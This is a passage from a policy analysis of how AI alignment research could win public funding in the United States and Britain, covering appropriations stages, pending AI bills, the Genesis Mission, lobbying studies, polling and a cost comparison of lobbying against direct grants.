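Supporters of public funding can reply that alignment budgets are tiny beside industry investment, so they can't change the pace of AI much. This answers well the fear that capabilities research relabelled as alignment would speed up AI. If half of a $100 million programme went to ordinary capabilities research, that $50 million would equal about 0.04% of the venture capital that AI start-ups raised in 2024. By Christiano's estimate of the effect of extra investment, it would bring human-level AI forward by a few hours at most. The more serious harm would be that alignment research lost half the programme's money.

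The reply is weaker for genuine discoveries, because an idea that takes few people and little time to develop can affect the whole industry. The 2017 RLHF paper had six authors, and its experiments with human feedback took between 30 minutes and five hours of people's time. Leading developers now use the method or close variants. Christiano expects accidental gains in capability from safety research to be a small part of total progress, since safety researchers are few and aren't trying to speed AI up. That may be true of most projects but not of the rare one that every company copies.

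Strict conditions on every grant would therefore burden many harmless projects to guard against a few risky ones. Programme staff could instead pick out the proposals that, if they succeeded, would make AI products noticeably easier to sell, and require the training comparison and outside review only for those. Applicants shouldn't make that judgement, because they would have a reason to deny that their work had commercial value.

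## Political obstacles and what lobbying can change

In the United States, a request for research funding needs approval at several separate stages, so an advocate can win the first few and still get nothing. In Britain, ministers and Treasury officials make most of the decision in one negotiation, so there are fewer points where a request can fail, but also fewer where an outsider can help it.

### From budget request to grant in the United States

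The federal budget year begins on 1 October, but agencies start planning for it more than a year earlier. President Trump sent Congress his budget for fiscal year 2027 on 3 April 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Energy and Water Development*, 2026). The House Appropriations Committee took up the bill for NSF and the Commerce Department on 13 May (Hill Heat, *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science*, 2026). It approved the Energy Department's bill a week later by 34 votes to 25 (Picon, *Appropriators add data center language to Energy-Water bill*, 2026). Senate appropriators didn't publish their drafts until November, six weeks into the budget year. Agencies have meanwhile been running on a stopgap law that continues 2026 funding until 11 December.

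| Stage | What an advocate can do | How the request can die |
|---|---|---|
| Agency and White House budget | Persuade officials to propose the programme | The White House budget office removes it before outsiders see it |
| Authorisation | Testify, suggest bill text, find sponsors in both parties | The bill never gets a vote, or sponsors attach it to something more controversial |
| Appropriation | Ask members to request a sum, or an instruction to an agency | The committee cuts the agency's total or rejects the source of the money |
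| Final negotiation | Ask party leaders to keep the item | Congress passes another stopgap, which usually bars new programmes |
| Award | Comment on the call for proposals and help universities apply | Officials delay the grants or redirect the money |

A programme doesn't always need its own authorisation. DARPA and NSF started AI Forge under existing powers. An authorisation also may not bring in much money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised about $15.7 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2024, but Congress appropriated about $9.1 billion (58%).

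The cheapest request is often for a sentence in the report that an appropriations committee publishes with each bill, telling agencies how to use the money. Most of these instructions aren't legally binding, but agencies usually follow them because the same committee will set their next budget. For 2027, the House committee directed NSF to prioritize research related to national security, particularly AI and quantum computing, according to AGU (2026), a society of earth and space scientists. Adding a clause that names interpretability and AI control could steer some of that money to alignment without increasing the total, though other NSF research would then get less.

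### Britain's spending reviews

The British government plans to hold a spending review every two years, in which departments bid for money and the Treasury agrees a total with each for several years ahead. The June 2025 review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and capital budgets, which include most research funding, up to 2029–30. The government launched the Alignment Project seven weeks later.

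Parliament still has to approve the spending every year but almost never changes it. The House of Commons last rejected a request in 1919, when it refused to fund a second bathroom for the Lord Chancellor. An advocate in Britain therefore needs to persuade a few ministers and officials before the review, and can gain less than an American advocate from winning over individual legislators. Members of Parliament can still help by questioning ministers and drawing attention to a subject.

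If the Treasury turns down a bid in private, outsiders may never learn that a department made it. The next spending review is due in 2027, but departments can move money within their totals between reviews, so a small grant programme doesn't have to wait until then. However, a multi-year settlement doesn't protect any particular programme. For example, AISI promised a second round of the Alignment Project and then didn't open one.

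### $100 million a year for CAISSI

No statute establishes CAISSI (the 2026 bills use its former acronym, CAISI). In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft bill that would do so. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present funding. The centre would write voluntary guidelines, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress in AI. Most of that is testing and standards work, so the $100 million would not be an alignment research budget even if Congress appropriated all of it.

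The draft also tied the centre's money to a much more divisive proposal, a three-year override of state laws on how developers build AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Some of the people most likely to want a larger budget for the centre therefore had a reason to oppose the bill that would provide it.

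The draft might have had to pass through eight House committees as a single bill, so its authors split it up. On 25 June the House Science Committee unanimously approved the part on the centre, but at only $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the sum "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's Republican chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

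An outside group could, at little cost, work out how many specialists the centre needs for each of its duties, what it would have to pay them and how much computing power they would use. Legislators who already agree that $20 million is too low might find such a budget more useful than another warning about AI.

The same committee voted 29–0 for a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. This programme gives academics computing power, data and tools, and could help university alignment groups if they got a reasonable share of the computing power.

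None of the bills had reached the House floor by 17 September. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte hoped to combine them for a vote in December. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), House Republicans still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

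The partnership behind the package may not last that long. Trahan has been rewriting its bill on catastrophic risks, the FRONTIER Act, to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. Hardly anyone in Congress seems to object to making the centre permanent. The greater danger is that the proposal will fail because an agreement about something else does.

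Success would only bring the centre to the next stage. In May, House appropriators proposed cutting its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by $160 million, to around $1 billion. Six weeks later, the Science Committee voted to double the amount Congress could spend on the centre.

### What the president's support did for Genesis

In his 2027 budget, President Trump asked for $1.2 billion for a new Energy Department office to run the Genesis Mission, which he had created by executive order. The appropriations committees left the office out of a House bill and a Senate draft. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* describes this as both chambers rejecting the request, but Congress hasn't yet agreed on a final budget.

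The source of the money seems to have been a large part of the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House wanted to take the $1.2 billion from unspent funds in the 2021 infrastructure law, along with $3.5 billion for power generation. The House Appropriations Committee included neither transfer, but it did not oppose the mission itself. Its *Committee Approves FY27 Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* presents the bill as furthering the president's order, and *Takeaways from the House Energy-Water spending bill* (Picon, 2026) found that the bill would increase support for AI. AGU reported in June that the committee also asked for more detail about the mission's costs and infrastructure.

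The Senate draft would allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work in three Energy Department offices, or 39% of what the White House wanted for a new office. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has been giving legislators demonstrations and technical help for months. He told FedScoop that he had "no bigger priority in my life than Congress".

If a programme with the president's name on it can lose most of the funding it requested this way, an alignment programme could too. Its advocates would do better to ask for money in an existing office's budget than for a new office funded by taking back money Congress had approved for other purposes. They should also have a breakdown of costs ready.

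Genesis also shows that an agency can do a lot before Congress agrees. The Energy Department gave out 278 awards in July, while its request for the new office was failing. Officials who wanted to fund alignment could start the same way, with a few million dollars from an existing programme. But their successors could easily stop the funding, because no law would require it.

### The $32 billion roadmap

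In May 2024 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, published a roadmap for AI policy with one other Democrat and two Republicans, after a series of private forums with executives, researchers and campaigners. The senators urged Congress to raise non-military spending on AI research to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible, a figure they took from a national commission on AI and security. The roadmap listed work on making AI transparent and explainable among many other subjects, so alignment would probably have received a small share of the money.

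Congress never provided the $32 billion. It financed most of the government in 2025 by extending the previous year's budgets. In 2026, NSF's main research account, which covers every science the agency supports, was $7.2 billion, less than a quarter of the roadmap's figure. The roadmap wasn't a bill and didn't identify a source for the money. It left the details to committees, and Schumer's party lost its Senate majority six months later.

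Schumer may get another chance. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and re-elected him as their Senate leader on 1 December. They will have 56 Senate seats, but opponents can block an ordinary spending bill unless 60 senators vote to end debate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans. They will also need the president's signature. A request on the scale of the roadmap seems much less likely to succeed than a request for a few tens of millions of dollars in a bill that both parties need to pass.

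### Smaller science budgets and competing requests

The White House asked Congress to cut NSF's main research account by more than half in 2027. Congress is unlikely to cut that much, but the House and Senate proposals differ widely. The table combines figures from AGU, Hill Heat and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*.

| | 2026 | White House request for 2027 | House committee | Senate draft |
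|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, all accounts | $8.75 billion | – | $7.0 billion | $8.8 billion |
| NSF, main research account | $7.18 billion | $3.41 billion | $6.44 billion | – |
| NIST | About $1.16 billion | – | About $1.0 billion | $1.1 billion |

A dash means these sources don't give a comparable figure. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) describes the Senate's increase for NSF as modest.

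The House bill would cut NSF's main research account by $736 million. If Congress also told NSF to spend $50 million of that account on alignment, the other research in it would lose $786 million. University groups that usually support more spending on science might then see alignment as a competitor. An alignment programme would cause less resentment under the Senate's draft.

AI is one of the few subjects attracting new money, but most of that money is for purposes other than alignment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress in July that federal research funding would fall in 2027 even as agencies put $5 billion into AI for science. Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that some of this money will come from NSF itself. NSF has announced more than $400 million for test beds and $100 million for data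 sets, according to FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026).

The Pentagon has asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That is over 1,000 times AI Forge's reported budget. The request depends on a special budget bill that Senator Chris Coons, a senior Democrat on defence spending, says Congress has run out of time to pass, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House*.

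Even legislators who worry about AI may prefer to fund something other than alignment research. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models, has also urged Congress to ensure the federal cybersecurity agency has enough staff and funding to protect hospitals, water systems and electricity grids. Defending a hospital from an AI-assisted attack is easier to explain to voters than studying a model's activations, and it may help them sooner.

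### Money that Congress votes but agencies don't spend

Winning an appropriation no longer guarantees that researchers will receive the money. At the July hearing, legislators asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration was holding up, and he replied that he didn't know the details. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* warns that, without stronger legal protections, the administration could continue to delay and redirect research money.

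The White House budget office has also proposed letting political appointees, instead of peer reviewers, choose which projects to fund. According to AIP's *Science Policy This Week* (2026), the stopgap law is blocking this rule, but the block could lapse in December unless Congress renews it. Appointees who liked the AI Action Plan might favour research on AI control. But they could reject a project for making a favoured company look bad, and researchers would have to worry about every change of administration.

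NSF's leadership is unsettled. Its acting head leaves at the end of the year, and a Senate committee chairman cancelled the vote on the president's nominee to replace him. According to the University of Washington's *Report for House Commerce-Justice-Science Approps Bill Now Available*, the administration has dismissed the entire National Science Board, which oversees the agency. CAISSI also lost two directors within a year. An advocate who spends months persuading a senior official may have to start again with a successor. Instructions that Congress writes into a law or committee report last longer, and permanent staff are more likely than appointees to still be there when the money arrives.

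### "Safety" and China

The word "safety" became a liability in Washington in early 2025. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. In June, the Commerce Department dropped the word when it renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Advocates adapted by writing about security and reliability instead. The committee voted unanimously for the bill that would have named the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which suggests that this approach works.

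Hostility to the word has weakened since then, at least in Congress. In November 2026, House members from both parties launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. One of its three chairs, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, is a Republican. A caucus cannot spend money, but its members can sign requests to appropriators, and Lau and colleagues report that the members of this one plan to help write AI bills.

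Competition with China is a stronger argument against regulation than against alignment research. Representative Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor of the Great American AI Act, warned that America could "regulate ourselves into falling behind China", but a grant to study why models deceive people doesn't slow any developer down. The China argument can still hurt alignment funding indirectly, by making speed the main reason to spend money on AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* justifies support for AI research as a way to improve American competitiveness. A proposal to make models faster would fit that aim more easily than a proposal to make them safer.

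### What the incidents of 2026 changed

The attack on Hugging Face in July and the incidents that followed made it harder to dismiss loss of control as science fiction. In September, 107 House Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. In November, Gottheimer and a Republican colleague introduced a bill that would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. The new caucus plans to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions.

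Most of these responses involve rules, testing and investigation, and none is a request for alignment grants. Legislators who have just seen an AI system attack a company understandably want to prevent another attack soon, which a research programme can't guarantee. The incidents seem to have reduced hostility to safety and shown that the danger is real, but they haven't increased science budgets, reduced turnover at agencies or created a group of voters who want research.

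Polls also show more concern about AI than demand for research. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were "more concerned than excited" about "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life", and 10% were "more excited than concerned". In a Gallup survey the same year, 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Willingness to accept slower development is weak evidence of whether people would pay for research.

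An NBC exit poll in November 2026 found that more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues in David Shor's figures, but the two results aren't comparable because the exit poll combined AI with data centres. It would have counted a voter who was angry about a new data centre's effect on electricity bills but had no opinion about alignment. It would be more useful to ask voters whether the government should spend $100 million a year on making AI systems controllable if the money had to come from other science programmes.

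### Who asks for the money, and who opposes it

Universities and scientific societies are the most experienced lobbyists for research funding. They mainly defend the total budgets of agencies such as NSF. This helps alignment because a new programme is easier to create when an agency's budget isn't falling, but these groups have little reason to push for alignment ahead of chemistry or astronomy.

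Requests for alignment research itself come mostly from small organisations such as AE Studio, the Federation of American Scientists and IAPS, which have all published proposals. In October 2024 an industry association and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI policy, organised a letter asking Congress to give what is now CAISI a permanent legal basis. More than 60 companies, universities and non-profits supported it, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. Two years later Congress still hasn't passed the law, which suggests that a lack of endorsements wasn't the main obstacle.

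Few people publicly oppose grants for alignment research itself. The opposition comes from legislators who want to cut science spending in general and from people who dislike something else in the same bill. Some advocates of stricter regulation also think that lobbying for a research budget is a poor use of influence. But the usual obstacle is that nobody with power over the budget cares enough to fight for the item, so advocates can't win just by rebutting their opponents' arguments.

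Frontier developers have mostly asked governments for things other than alignment research funding. In their 2025 advice to the Trump administration on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, permission to train on copyrighted material and help with infrastructure, while Anthropic asked for government testing of models, tighter export controls and much more electricity. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, says large developers now agree with safety advocates on disclosure, transparency and outside audits. That agreement could lead to a law, but these measures would not fund research.

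Companies will contribute to a public programme that is useful to them. They have promised Genesis a combined $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other help, according to FedScoop. Advocates could ask developers for similar contributions to AI Forge, starting with access to model activations. A senator might be more willing to fund a programme if several companies had already committed resources to it.

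### Studies of lobbying for research money

The best evidence that lobbying can change how research money is spent comes from medicine. In a 2015 paper in *Management Science*, Deepak Hegde and Bhaven Sampat studied groups that lobby for research on rare diseases. When a group lobbied more, Congress was more likely to mention its disease in the instructions it gives the NIH alongside the budget. The NIH tended to respond to these "soft earmarks" by funding more research on the disease, even though they don't set aside a sum or name a recipient. Scientists still chose among the research proposals.

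A 2012 paper by the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best covered 53 diseases over 19 years and found that each additional $1,000 of lobbying was associated with about $25,000 more research funding for the disease the following year. A group that spent $1 million couldn't count on getting $25 million, because a promising discovery or a celebrity's diagnosis can increase both lobbying and funding, and the first dollars may achieve more than later ones.

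In a 2006 paper in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, John de Figueiredo and Brian Silverman estimated how much universities gained by lobbying for earmarks, which are sums Congress sets aside for a particular recipient. The gain depended almost entirely on who represented the university in Congress.

| University's representation | Earmarked money per dollar of lobbying |
|---|---|
| A senator on the Senate Appropriations Committee | $11 to $17 |
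| A member on the House Appropriations Committee | $20 to $36 |
| Neither | About zero |

These are average returns for universities that chose to lobby, which may have had better projects or connections than the rest. One university's earmark may also come at the expense of another's, so the figures don't show that lobbying increased total research. Earmark rules have also become stricter. Congress largely banned earmarks from 2011 to 2020, and for 2027 the part of the budget that covers the Energy Department allows them only for certain water projects, according to the Congressional Research Service.

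### A cause without patients or districts

Disease groups have an advantage over alignment advocates because a legislator can meet a sick child and her parents, who will remember how he voted. Most of the people that alignment research is meant to protect don't know they are at risk, and many of them live in other countries or haven't been born yet. Parents whose children were harmed by chatbots have testified before Congress, but they have mainly asked for rules and legal liability rather than research funding. Lobbying for alignment would therefore probably return less than Best found for diseases.

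De Figueiredo and Silverman's results suggest concentrating on the few dozen appropriators, through universities in their states and districts, rather than lobbying all 535 members of Congress alike. AI Forge could make this easier, because universities that receive its grants will have staff and students who would lose out if the programme closed. A professor who explains her project to her own representative may have more influence than a think tank with a better report.

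This approach would tend to spread money across many states, including to universities with weak proposals. Hegde and Sampat's soft earmarks avoid some of that waste. Advocates could ask appropriators to tell NSF to run a competition on AI control or interpretability, with a minimum budget, and let reviewers pick the winners. Because the cause has few voters behind it, asking for a sentence that a legislator can easily add is also more realistic than asking for a large new programme.

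The yearly defence authorisation bill is another possible route. Congress has passed one every year for more than six decades, so an item attached to it is less likely to fail for lack of a vote. Legislators are already trying to add controls on AI chip exports to the 2027 version. The bill could authorise more work by DARPA on AI control, although Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

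Timing matters as much as the choice of bill. Members usually send their requests to appropriators in the spring, so a campaign that begins in January 2027 could still affect the budget year that starts that October. The new Democratic majority will be choosing its priorities at the same time. According to Semafor, some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take over some of their committees' work. Advocates who wait for Congress to decide which panel or committee is responsible for AI could miss the spring deadline.

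A donor also has to compare lobbying with paying for research directly. Suppose a campaign costs $3 million and aims to win a $100 million programme, of which 60% would buy extra research. The campaign has to raise the chance of success by five percentage points to produce as much research, on average, as spending the $3 million on grants that are entirely additional:

$3 million ÷ ($100 million × 0.60) = 5%

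If the programme lasted three years at the same budget, an increase of 1.7 points would be enough. Nobody has measured how far a campaign for alignment research moves these odds, and we can't infer it from the studies of diseases and universities. A small campaign for a specific sentence in a committee report would be easier to evaluate, because its backers would know within a year whether the report included the sentence and whether the agency had acted on it.
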